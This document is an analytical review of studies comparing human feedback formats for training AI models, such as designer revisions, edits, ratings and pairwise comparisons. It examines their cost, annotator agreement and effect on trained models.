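*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, is the most direct test of corrections against binary comparisons. The researchers recruited 21 professional designers at the company, with 2 to more than 30 years' experience, to help improve the code that Qwen2.5-Coder writes for app screens. The designers gave feedback on screens the model had generated, after the researchers had used an automatic quality score to remove the obviously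 bad ones.

Each designer used each of four interfaces for ten and a half minutes, in random order. The designers produced 1,460 annotations in total, which the researchers converted into preference pairs.

| Interface | What the designer did | Resulting pair | Annotations | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Picked the better of two screens | Chosen screen over the other | 1,063 | 49.2% |
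| Commenting | Typed a list of criticisms | Qwen's rewrite over the original | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketching | Drew boxes or points on the screen, with a comment on each | The same, but Qwen also saw the code for each marked element | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revising | Changed the screen in design software | Designer's version over the original | 64 | 76.1% |

The agreement figures come from a test in which six members of the research team picked the better design in pairs from every format, without knowing which one the designer's feedback had favoured. They agreed with the rankings about half the time, as would be expected by chance, but preferred the designer's revision to the original about three-quarters of the time.

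If the team's 695 judgements were spread evenly over the formats, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points. That would make the difference between revising and ranking far too large to be chance, though the difference between sketching and commenting could be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues use agreement as a proxy for data quality, but agreement also depends on how hard the question is. A revised screen differs from the original because a professional tried to improve it. The two screens in a ranking pair were drafts by the same model that had passed the same filter, so two people with excellent judgement could easily disagree about them. A ranking could reflect a designer's goals perfectly and still count as a disagreement if the researchers wanted something else.

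Corrections have an advantage when people disagree. In one of the researchers' examples, a checkout screen makes the total price hard to find. One designer might highlight the price with colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. If they had to rank those two solutions, their labels might conflict. But both corrections improve on the original, so a model can learn from both.

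### Which formats improved the model

The researchers trained a separate reward model on the pairs from each format. It scored a picture of a screen against a written description, and its loss for each pair was

max(0, s(worse screen) − s(better screen) + 0.01)

where s is the score. The loss is zero once the better screen is ahead by at least 0.01. Every format therefore ended up as binary comparisons, with no record of how much better a screen was or why. The richer formats could help only by producing more informative pairs.

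The researchers had the screen-writing model generate 32 pages for each of thousands of new descriptions and scored the pages with the reward model. They then trained the screen-writing model to favour the highest-scoring page over a random one from the same 32. They did not train it directly on the designers' revisions.

The same six researchers then made 405 blind comparisons between screens from different models. The models trained on sketches and revisions did significantly better than both the original model and the one trained on rankings. The sketch model scored slightly higher than the revision model, but the difference wasn't significant. The models trained on comments and rankings didn't differ significantly from the original, and the rankings model scored lowest.

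Designers had spent the same time on each format, so this comparison already accounts for speed. They gave nearly five rankings a minute, while a revision took almost three and a half minutes. Wu and colleagues think sketches did so well because designers made about three times as many sketches as revisions, which made up for the sketches' lower agreement.

The failure of comments suggests that longer feedback is not necessarily better. Designers typed about 87 characters per comment, compared with 42 when they could draw a box. Short remarks were often easy to act on, such as "make this text larger", while long ones tended to be about the whole screen, such as "poor information hierarchy". Qwen had to turn such comments into new code, and the researchers expect stronger models to do this better.

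The study may also underrate rankings. Each reward model trained for 100 steps on batches of 32 pairs, and about half of those pairs had automatic labels instead of designers' labels. Each model therefore trained on roughly 1,600 designer pairs, which is 25 passes through the revisions but only one and a half through the rankings. Longer training might have helped the rankings more than the revisions. The designers also had to choose between screens picked at random, whereas a developer could choose more informative pairs.

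The designers' feedback does not account for all of the improvement. A reward model that used no designer feedback also led to better screens than the original model's, partly by avoiding obvious flaws such as overlapping text.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the reward model trained on 181 sketches to improve two other Qwen models. Both got significantly better, and judges preferred the stronger one's screens to those of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is impressive for less than four hours of designers' time. But the researchers tested only the sketching data, so the experiment doesn't show whether rankings would have improved these models as much.

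### How far the Apple result extends

The designers were experts at the task the richer formats required. They estimated that they spend 33% of their working time on revisions and only 9% on anything like ranking. A customer who dislikes a screen may not know how to fix it, and might make it worse by revising it.

Visual work also suits these formats. A designer can draw a box around a cramped button, software can find the code that produces it, and a judge can quickly see whether the new version is better. Faults in a written answer can be harder to see, since they may be omissions or false claims that look like true ones. The judges in the study saw only a single screenshot, so they couldn't tell whether an app was easy to use.

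The judges belonged to the team that ran the study, and the model was instructed to make pages that resembled an award-winning iOS app. People who work at Apple presumably have similar ideas about what that looks like, but designers elsewhere may not.

The designers never judged the trained models. Other experts liked the results, which is a good sign, but the study didn't test whether the models did what each designer wanted.

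### Edits of written answers

NVIDIA collected edits of ordinary chatbot answers on a much larger scale. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people comment on each answer, then gave the comments that agreed most with each other to separate annotators, who edited the answer. The dataset contains edits of 14,461 answers, including code and text in 13 languages.

When the work is split this way, the edit serves the commenters' goals only if the editor follows their comments. At first, many editors instead changed what they thought needed changing. These bad edits made answers 122 characters shorter on average, while good edits of the same answers made them 33 characters longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors deleted text because deleting is easier than writing. A system that treated those deletions as the best possible corrections would infer that people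 want shorter answers.

A model trained to imitate good edits left the answer unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the comments described clear faults. Edited answers share most of their words with the draft, so copying the draft's next word is nearly always a good guess. The researchers fixed this with a reward model trained to prefer good edits over bad edits and unchanged copies.

The researchers then used the trained models to comment on and edit a chatbot's answers before the user saw them. Annotators compared the edited answers with the originals for 44 prompts. They preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, with 21 ties. The researchers didn't train a model on comparisons by the same annotators, so we don't know whether edits were a better use of their time than comparisons.

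Experts can differ in how much they change the same piece of creative writing. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with formal training to improve 1,057 paragraphs written by language models, and the writers made 8,035 edits. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 changes per paragraph and the other two made about six each.

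All three writers objected to numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" in one story. The first changed this to "The numbers stared back", the second had the numbers race and tumble over one another, and the third deleted the phrase. They may have disagreed about which version was best, but their edits show that all three wanted the original simile removed. In a separate test, writers generally preferred paragraphs edited by other writers to those edited by a model, and preferred both to the unedited ones.

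In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same researchers later trained reward models on these edits, using just 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and the writers' scores for each. The best reward model picked the better text 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, while most leading language models then available barely beat chance. When nine experienced writers compared new texts, they agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, or 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point.

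These results show that a reward model can learn something about good writing from edits that general-purpose models had not learned. They don't isolate the effect of using edits rather than comparisons, because the edits came from trained writers and the researchers didn't have the same writers spend the same time comparing unedited paragraphs.

### Three ways to train on one edit

People also edit drafts for their own purposes, as when they fix an email before they send it. These edits cost the developer nothing, and the user has a reason to get them right. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, distinguish three ways to use them:

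- as a demonstration, by training the model to imitate the edited text
- as a preference pair, with the edited text above the draft
- as a cost, by counting how much the user had to change

The number of words a user changes can be a misleading measure of how serious a mistake is. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" alters one word, while rewriting a greeting alters several, so the dangerous mistake would look smaller. An answer that the user gives up on without editing gets a count of zero.

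A model trained to imitate edited answers learns their remaining flaws when people fix only part of a draft. Misra and colleagues prove that if a user turns any draft into the ideal answer with a probability of at least γ, the edited answers can still be up to 1 − γ times as far from ideal behaviour as the drafts were. Up to 10% of the distance can remain when γ is 0.9, and up to 90% when it is 0.1. Collecting more edits doesn't help, because even a perfect imitator would reproduce the half-finished ones.

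Preference pairs avoid this limit because they imply only that the edit improved the draft, so training can continue in the same direction beyond the edit. But the proof for pairs assumes that users change one answer into another, rather than the reverse, in proportion to how much likelier the second answer is under ideal behaviour. NVIDIA's editors suggest that this assumption could fail if deleting is easier than writing, because people would then turn long answers into short ones more often than their preferences alone would explain.

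Misra and colleagues tested imitation and pairs with a language model as the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences, such as wanting summaries in bullet points, and edited drafts to fit either all of them or only some at a time. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit after training, relative to the length of the answer, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
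|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitating partial edits did almost nothing to improve summaries. Preference pairs worked well for emails but made summaries worse when the edits were thorough. Combining the two methods worked best by far on summaries but didn't help with emails in one case. The value of an edit therefore depends heavily on how the developer uses it. The simulated user could also write any edit, which removes the main difficulty real people have with this format.

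### Judging what one cannot produce

The best argument for comparisons is that people can often judge what they can't do. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. To demonstrate a backflip, the annotator would have had to control the forces in the robot's joints from moment to moment. Corrections would have been hardly any easier, because someone who sees the robot land on its head knows it has failed but not which joint should have pushed harder.

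A model that only imitates demonstrations is unlikely to outperform the people who gave them, whereas a model trained on judgements can keep improving as long as annotators can tell which output is better.

Another weakness of edits is that they stay close to the draft. In the 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 74% of the writers' edits replaced existing text with something of similar length, and only 8% were insertions. By an automatic measure, about 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the original meaning, though the researchers admit that their cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. For *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA collected no corrections for answers that most annotators had rated as not helpful, because those answers would have needed a complete rewrite.

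In the drug-dose case, the best reply might start by asking how old the patient is. An annotator correcting the dose in answer B is unlikely to think of this. A comparison helps only if one of the replies already asks about age, but if the model does so in one of its many attempts, an annotator who would never have thought of the question can still pick that attempt. An annotator writing a demonstration isn't tied to a draft, but has to think of the question themselves.

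Anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip, but producing one is much harder. The gap between judging and producing is smaller for some other tasks. Only someone who knows the right dose can see that 50 mg is wrong, and they can correct it by deleting a zero. Apple's designers could also usually fix the faults they noticed, but the people who use their apps may be better off choosing between two screens.

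## How much effort each format takes and how far annotators agree

A designer at Apple could have ranked about seventeen pairs in the time they took to revise one screen. A developer with a fixed budget therefore needs to know how much effort each format takes and how reliable the answers are.

Researchers usually measure effort by timing annotators and asking them how hard the work was. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how successful people felt. Researchers measure reliability by checking how often two annotators give the same answer, or how often one annotator repeats an answer when shown the same item again.

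Raw agreement makes formats with few possible answers look good, because two people who click at random on binary comparisons will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance agreement is 50%, two annotators who agree on 80% of binary comparisons have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement, so values from different studies are hard to compare. Kappa also depends on how hard the items are to judge, and is likely to be low when the outputs are as similar as the drafts Apple's designers ranked.

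### What disagreement can mean

If one annotator picks answer A in the drug-dose case and another picks B, one may have clicked carelessly, the two may want different things from a chatbot, or only the first may have noticed the wrong dose. Collecting more labels would average out careless clicks but not the other two causes of disagreement.

High agreement is no guarantee of quality either. Five annotators who all overlook the overdose and like B's tone will agree perfectly.

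Differences in agreement between subjects can hint at why annotators disagree. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Kappa was 0.43 overall, but it was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, as you would expect if some of the disagreement came from taste. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper limit for a model trained on the labels. That limit seems too low. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs and two of the three agreed on the rest, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual expert about 86% of the time.

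### Ratings against comparisons

Three studies had the same people give both ratings and comparisons.

Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, showed people videos of an avatar that gestured as it talked. Each of 100 participants judged ten pairs of videos by one method and then by the other. The two methods were choosing the video with more human-like movements, with "equal" as an option, and rating each video from 1 to 5.

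In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting each rated 50 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, each specialist compared 612 pairs drawn from the same paintings.

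| Study | Kappa, ratings | Kappa, comparisons | Time, ratings | Time, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 0.14 | 0.23 | 31 s per two videos | 25 s per pair |
| Captions | 0.69 | 0.85 (different images), 0.78 (same image) | 10.2 s per caption | 9.5 s per pair |
| Paintings | 0.31 | 0.37 | 12–46 s per painting | 21–28 s per pair |

Comparisons produced higher agreement in all three studies. In the gesture study, both figures are low, but they describe single participants, and averaging over several people removes much of the noise. If one person's answers have reliability r, the average of k people's answers has reliability

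k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.23 and twelve people, this gives 0.78, close to the 0.77 that Wolfert and colleagues estimated directly for comparisons. With r = 0.14, reaching 0.78 would take about 22 people.

This calculation is somewhat unfair to ratings. The measures in the gesture study count it as disagreement when one rater scores more harshly than another, even if both put the videos in the same order. A developer who only wants the order could correct for harshness.

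The six-second difference is also hard to interpret, because participants could play both videos at once when comparing them but not when rating them. Participants did not clearly prefer either method. An estimated 56% preferred comparisons, with a 95% interval of 46% to 66%. Those who rated first preferred comparisons, while those who compared first had no reliable preference.

The caption study converted ratings into comparisons before measuring agreement, which removes the problem of harsh raters. But many of its comparisons were easy. Paired captions of different images differed by an average of 2.6 points on the original dataset's five-point scale. Pairs describing the same image differed by an average of 1.2 points, and agreement on them was lower.

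Comparing captions was less than a second faster on average than rating them, and three of the eight people were slower at comparing different images than at rating. Minni and colleagues point out that a comparison requires about twice as much reading as a rating. They cite a study of paintings, which need no reading, where a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

### What the experts' ratings added

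The painting study is the fairest of the three tests, because the researchers converted the ratings into outcomes for the same 612 pairs that the experts had compared. All five experts in a group agreed on 42.4% of these pairs when they compared them directly, but on only 28.7% when the researchers inferred the outcomes from ratings. Individual experts' rankings were also closer to the group's consensus when they came from comparisons, with correlations between 0.777 and 0.923, than when they came from ratings, with correlations between 0.714 and 0.870.

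The experts spent about 7 hours in total on the ratings and about 108 on the comparisons. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from the whole group's comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from the whole group's ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, so they don't show that the ratings were more accurate. But the results suggest that a developer who needs a rough ranking quickly should consider ratings.

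Unlike the comparisons, the ratings also recorded whether the experts thought each painting was good. However, the experts used the scale very differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for each score. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by using only the ratings on which the experts nearly agreed. They picked up to two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 as anchors, and used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them. When they turned the comparisons into scores by two statistical methods, the results differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them.

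A developer could likewise ask pharmacists to compare many medical answers and rate only a few. The ratings would show where on the scale an answer becomes safe to send to a patient.

The painting study also helps separate random error from differences in taste, because the experts saw 30 of their pairs twice. Each expert gave the same answer both times for between 78% and 93% of those pairs. Suppose that all five experts in a group had the same taste, that each pair had two possible answers, and that experts sometimes slipped at random. If they repeated their answers 85% of the time, each would give their real preference about 92% of the time, and all five would agree on about 65% of pairs. Even if they repeated their answers only 78% of the time, all five would agree on about 52%. They actually agreed on 42.4%, so they probably differed in taste or in what they noticed. However, experts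 who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they were.

### Whole answers against single sentences

Comparisons and ratings usually cover a whole output. Span feedback asks annotators to look at its parts, which may change both effort and agreement. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this with six physicians and 300 answers to real patients' questions. A third of the answers came from physicians and the rest from GPT-4 and a Llama model.

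The physicians judged whether an answer was correct and relevant and whether it communicated risks. They rated either the whole answer or up to six of its sentences, one at a time. The ranges in the table come from two ways of combining the sentence ratings.

| Measure | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Kappa, relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
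| Kappa, communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |
| Time per answer | 239 s | 460 s |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Effort (out of 7) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Felt success (out of 7) | 6.0 | 6.3 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that judging single sentences suits checking facts, because a physician can check each statement separately. But whether a sentence is relevant depends on the rest of the answer, and a missing warning doesn't appear in any of the sentences being judged.

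This explanation is plausible, but the high agreement on correctness is weaker evidence than it looks. In the sentence-level condition, the average correctness scores for the three sources were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, so the physicians approved almost everything. The researchers used a version of kappa that assumes that raters choosing among three ratings would agree by chance a third of the time. Under that assumption, two physicians who each approved a random 97% of sentences would agree about 94% of the time and have a kappa of 0.91. The physicians may well have caught the same errors, but we can't tell from this kappa.

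The format also changed the scores. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when annotators judged them whole, well below the models' answers, but 0.99 when annotators judged each sentence. Bologna and colleagues think the annotators had marked these answers down for being short. That would be a bias in a correctness rating, but annotators who judge whole answers can also notice important omissions, which sentence-level judgements would miss.

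The physicians' comments help to explain the workload scores. One found single sentences tricky because they still had to be put in context. Another found them more mentally demanding but preferred them because the judgements had more depth and felt better. With only six physicians, differences of half a point on a questionnaire are weak evidence.

Each physician also judged six answers from the start of the study a second time. Their judgements of correctness matched their earlier ones 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. For risks, the figures were 47% and 67%. Six answers are too few to establish a difference between the two formats.

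Judging only three sentences per answer took about half as long, and the scores correlated at above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Judging three sentences works well for estimating a chatbot's overall accuracy, but it's riskier for training on individual answers. If an eight-sentence answer states the dose in one sentence, three sentences chosen at random will miss it five times out of eight.

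### How difficult people say a format is

Self-reports may miss differences in effort that show up in completion times. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked 720 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about the populations of countries, the earnings of films and the prices of paintings. Each question had four options, and workers either picked the top one or ranked all four. Some also predicted which option other people would choose most often, or predicted a whole ranking, which made six formats. Each worker used two of the formats and rated them for difficulty and expressiveness.

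People took longer when they had to make more complex predictions. Yet they rated all six formats as about equally difficult and equally expressive.

People's votes and their predictions of how others would vote were each about as accurate as guessing, but combining them identified the right answer significantly more often. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect most others to agree. Those who know it isn't expect to be outnumbered, so the correct answer gets more votes than predicted.

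This is a problem for Metz and colleagues' proposal to measure expressiveness by how people feel about a format, since a format can evidently add useful information without feeling more expressive. But Hosseini and colleagues asked questions with factual answers, and nobody could write feedback in their own words. People who want to explain what they dislike about a chatbot's reply might find a written comment much more expressive than a click.

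### Improving the comparison itself

A study that compares two formats also compares two interfaces, and the interface can affect both agreement and speed. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), where annotators scored translations, clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a colour-coded scale reduced disagreement between annotators and between repeated judgements by the same annotator. Showing two translations side by side instead of one also reduced the average time per translation. Showing more than two didn't save further time, and three gave the best combination of speed and quality. The annotators were still giving scores, so a better layout can give ratings some of the advantages of comparisons.

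In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to improve binary comparisons of long texts. Their interface uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims. It fades claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. The annotator can still read the original text and records only which response is better.

In the drug-dose case, this would put "take 5 mg" next to "take 50 mg", so the annotator would be much more likely to notice the difference. The list of claims would mostly omit B's friendly tone, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

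In a test of DxHF, 160 people each made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary interface. They chose the dataset's preferred response in 66.3% of comparisons with DxHF and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 who were less certain of their answers, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

The gain of 4.7 points roughly doubles the information each choice provides about the dataset's label, because accuracy of 61.6% is not far above chance. By the measure used earlier for clicks, a choice provides about 0.04 bits at 61.6% accuracy and about 0.08 bits at 66.3%. DxHF therefore provided more information per minute if the ordinary comparison took longer than 18 seconds, which seems likely for two responses of at least five sentences each.

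However, the label is only an earlier annotator's choice, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that annotator. Software that directs everyone's attention to the same claims could raise agreement without helping people express their own goals. One participant warned that people might read the claims and never form an impression of the whole text. Shi and colleagues excluded conversations that required professional knowledge, so they didn't test cases like the drug dose.

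*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets people compare many outputs at once. The software arranges clips of a simulated robot by similarity. The user picks two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The software turns this answer into ordinary preference pairs.

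Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary comparisons, teaching a one-legged robot to move to the right.

| Result | Ordinary comparisons | Groupwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | – | 86.7% more |
| Pairs that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
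| Sessions with the better robot | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The trained behaviour was better on average, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. If the two interfaces were equally good, a given interface would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time. Participants found groupwise comparison harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called it more cognitively demanding.

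In groupwise comparison, one decision about two groups of five clips counts as five pairs, so each extra pair adds less information than a separate judgement would. In simulations where an algorithm chose the groups and each method could supply only a fixed number of pairs, groupwise comparison did worse than ordinary comparison. It did better when simulated users chose the groups themselves, but those users could see the true rewards, while real people have to judge from the clips.

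Both interfaces still produced only binary preferences, so changing what annotators see may provide some of the gains people hope to get from richer formats. The studies use different measures, though, so we can't tell from them whether the interface matters as much as the format. Groupwise comparison also seems hard to extend to chatbots, because people can take in a group of short clips at a glance but would have to read every answer in a group.

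### When a richer answer costs little

Annotators spend part of their time understanding the outputs and part answering. When understanding takes most of the time, giving a richer answer adds little. This probably explains why marking passages and giving reasons added only 9% to the time for a comparison in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, and why stating a willingness to pay added only about 6–10%.

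Writing a comment can greatly increase annotation time when the outputs are short. A 20-second comment would make a four-second judgement of two robot clips take six times as long, but it would add only about 5% to a 419-second comparison from CH-Wang and colleagues' study.

Richer feedback can add a lot of effort even when outputs are long, because some formats require new thinking. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians took almost twice as long to judge sentences as to judge the whole answer, since they had to make up to 18 judgements instead of three. Revisions were slow for Apple's designers because they had to think of an improvement and carry it out, however quickly they had understood the screen.

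In the drug-dose case, the extra effort depends on the annotator. A pharmacist who has already spotted the wrong dose can underline it in a second or two. Other annotators would have to look up the right dose, which might take longer than reading both answers. But they would also need to know it to choose well between A and B, so judging the answers properly would take most of that time in any format.

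## Whether the answers reflect preferences the annotator already holds

A richer answer is worth the extra effort only if the annotator has something more to report. A pharmacist comparing an answer that says 5 mg with one that says 50 mg surely does. The same pharmacist may never have considered whether a chatbot should begin with "Happy to help!", but will probably write something if the form has a box for comments on tone. The developer would then be training on a preference that didn't exist until the pharmacist filled in the form.

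### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and reversals

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that RLHF labels often don't record real preferences.

Some labels may be non-attitudes, which are answers people give when they have no opinion on the matter. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. People may answer to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

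Other labels may reflect preferences that annotators construct while labeling. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't already have a complete ranking of the options, and build a preference from whatever seems relevant when they answer. People can therefore choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

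The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and yet put a higher number on the one they rejected. This is called a preference reversal. Suppose someone considers two gambles:

- the safe gamble, a 90% chance of winning $10
- the long shot, a 10% chance of winning $100

A person choosing between a safe gamble and a long shot takes the safe gamble. Asked how much cash would be exactly as good as each gamble, they say $8 for the safe gamble and $12 for the long shot. These prices rank the gambles in the opposite order from the choice.

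No single ranking fits both answers, and a trader could exploit this. If the person owns the long shot, they will swap it for the safe gamble, which they prefer. They will then sell the safe gamble for $8 and buy back the long shot for $12, which leaves them with the gamble they started with and $4 less. A common explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose between gambles, and mainly about the size of the prize when they set a price.

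Willingness to pay, the format Whitfill and Slocum used, requires annotators to state a price they may not have had in mind before being asked. Their annotators usually chose the model that their stated amounts had favored. But they had priced the same few responses just before choosing, and may have wanted to be consistent.

### Ratings and choices for the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran the main test of this problem on language-model outputs in *Peering Through Preferences*, using 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either rated each answer alone from 1 to 7, or saw both answers and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three workers' judgments in each format and checked whether the ratings implied the same result as the choices.

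| Ratings and choices for a pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner when workers chose | 27.5% |
| A winner by ratings, but "equal" when workers chose | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two formats therefore gave different results for 59.4% of pairs (the paper's headline figure is 60%). About three-quarters of these mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other, so the figure does not mean that most feedback would reverse in another format. Reversals, where the two formats produced different winners, made up 14.2% of all pairs. They are still a serious problem, because both formats produced a winner for only 41.5% of pairs, and about a third of those were reversals.

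The study's design explains some of the ties. The "equal" button was marked "Use Sparingly", which would have discouraged ties among people choosing between answers, while nothing discouraged people from giving two answers the same rating. About 80% of answers were also rated above 4 out of 7, so many pairs were bound to get the same rating.

Ties are also a common cause of disagreement when everyone uses the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice.

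The experiment also can't show that people contradicted themselves, because 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly describe the two sets of answers as coming from the same annotators. Some of the inconsistency must be ordinary disagreement between people.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, counting a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as a half, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table above have 63.1% agreement (40.6 + 45.0 ÷ 2). So changing the format made about as much difference as changing the person. The comparison is slightly unfair because three people's combined answers should be steadier than one person's, and some effect of format probably remains.

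Better evidence for such an effect comes from GPT-3.5. The researchers had it both rate responses and choose between them, which removes differences between people, and its ratings and choices conflicted for 58% of 42,000 pairs. Again, most of the conflicts involved ties, and only 8.9% of pairs had opposite winners. However, we can't infer from a language model's inconsistency how often a person would be inconsistent.

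Whether annotators see the answers together may matter more than whether they give a number. In 58% of 500 pairs, ratings given to the two answers side by side conflicted with ratings given to each answer separately.

### What people noticed in each format

Bansal and colleagues also collected written explanations for 50 of the prompts, again from separate groups for ratings and choices. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules. Both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer answer, and one of them called the shorter answer "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the longer answer on its own listed the rules it had broken and gave it about 2 out of 7, while the shorter answer got about 4.

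It makes sense that an annotator would check a single answer against the instructions but look for differences when given two. But the examples don't establish which qualities each format favours. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher and care more about accuracy when they compare, the opposite of what happened in these examples.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that comparisons lead AI judges to exaggerate small and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style. This supports the idea that the format changes what a judge attends to, though it doesn't show how people behave.

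In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, the same experts used both formats. Agreement was higher with comparisons than with numerical scores for 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. This suggests that the experts did have views about artistic conception, and that much of the inconsistency came from turning those views into numbers.

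### The format of the final test

If formats favour different qualities, they may also favour different models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model then picked the answer it scored highest from 64 Alpaca answers. People compared the selected answers with those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much higher the selected answers' win rate was than that of a randomly picked Alpaca answer.

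| How people judged the answers | Gain from the model trained on ratings | Gain from the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The researchers conclude that each kind of test favours models trained on the same kind of feedback. The first row supports this, but the 0.7-point difference in the second could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the advantage of training on choices disappeared when people gave ratings. The same pattern appeared in another test where both reward models used the same loss, so the difference seems to come from the labels.

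This complicates the last premise of the argument for richer feedback, that the trained behaviour fits the annotator's goal better. Most tests of that premise end with people choosing between two outputs, which may favour models trained on such choices. Any such bias would work against models trained on richer feedback, but such a model can still win, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study of marked passages.

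### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. To tell them apart, they propose repeating an item later, rewording an item without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the responses, and checking whether an annotator's answers to related items are consistent.

They applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart.

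| Kind of answer | Cases | Example of one person's scores for the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
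| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | Agreement with a moral judgement about insurrection leaders: 63 and 85 |

These counts don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified the cases partly by subject. They put all 18 inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges under non-attitudes, because they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about them. But someone who wanted a warmer greeting on one occasion and a brisker one on another would also give inconsistent scores.

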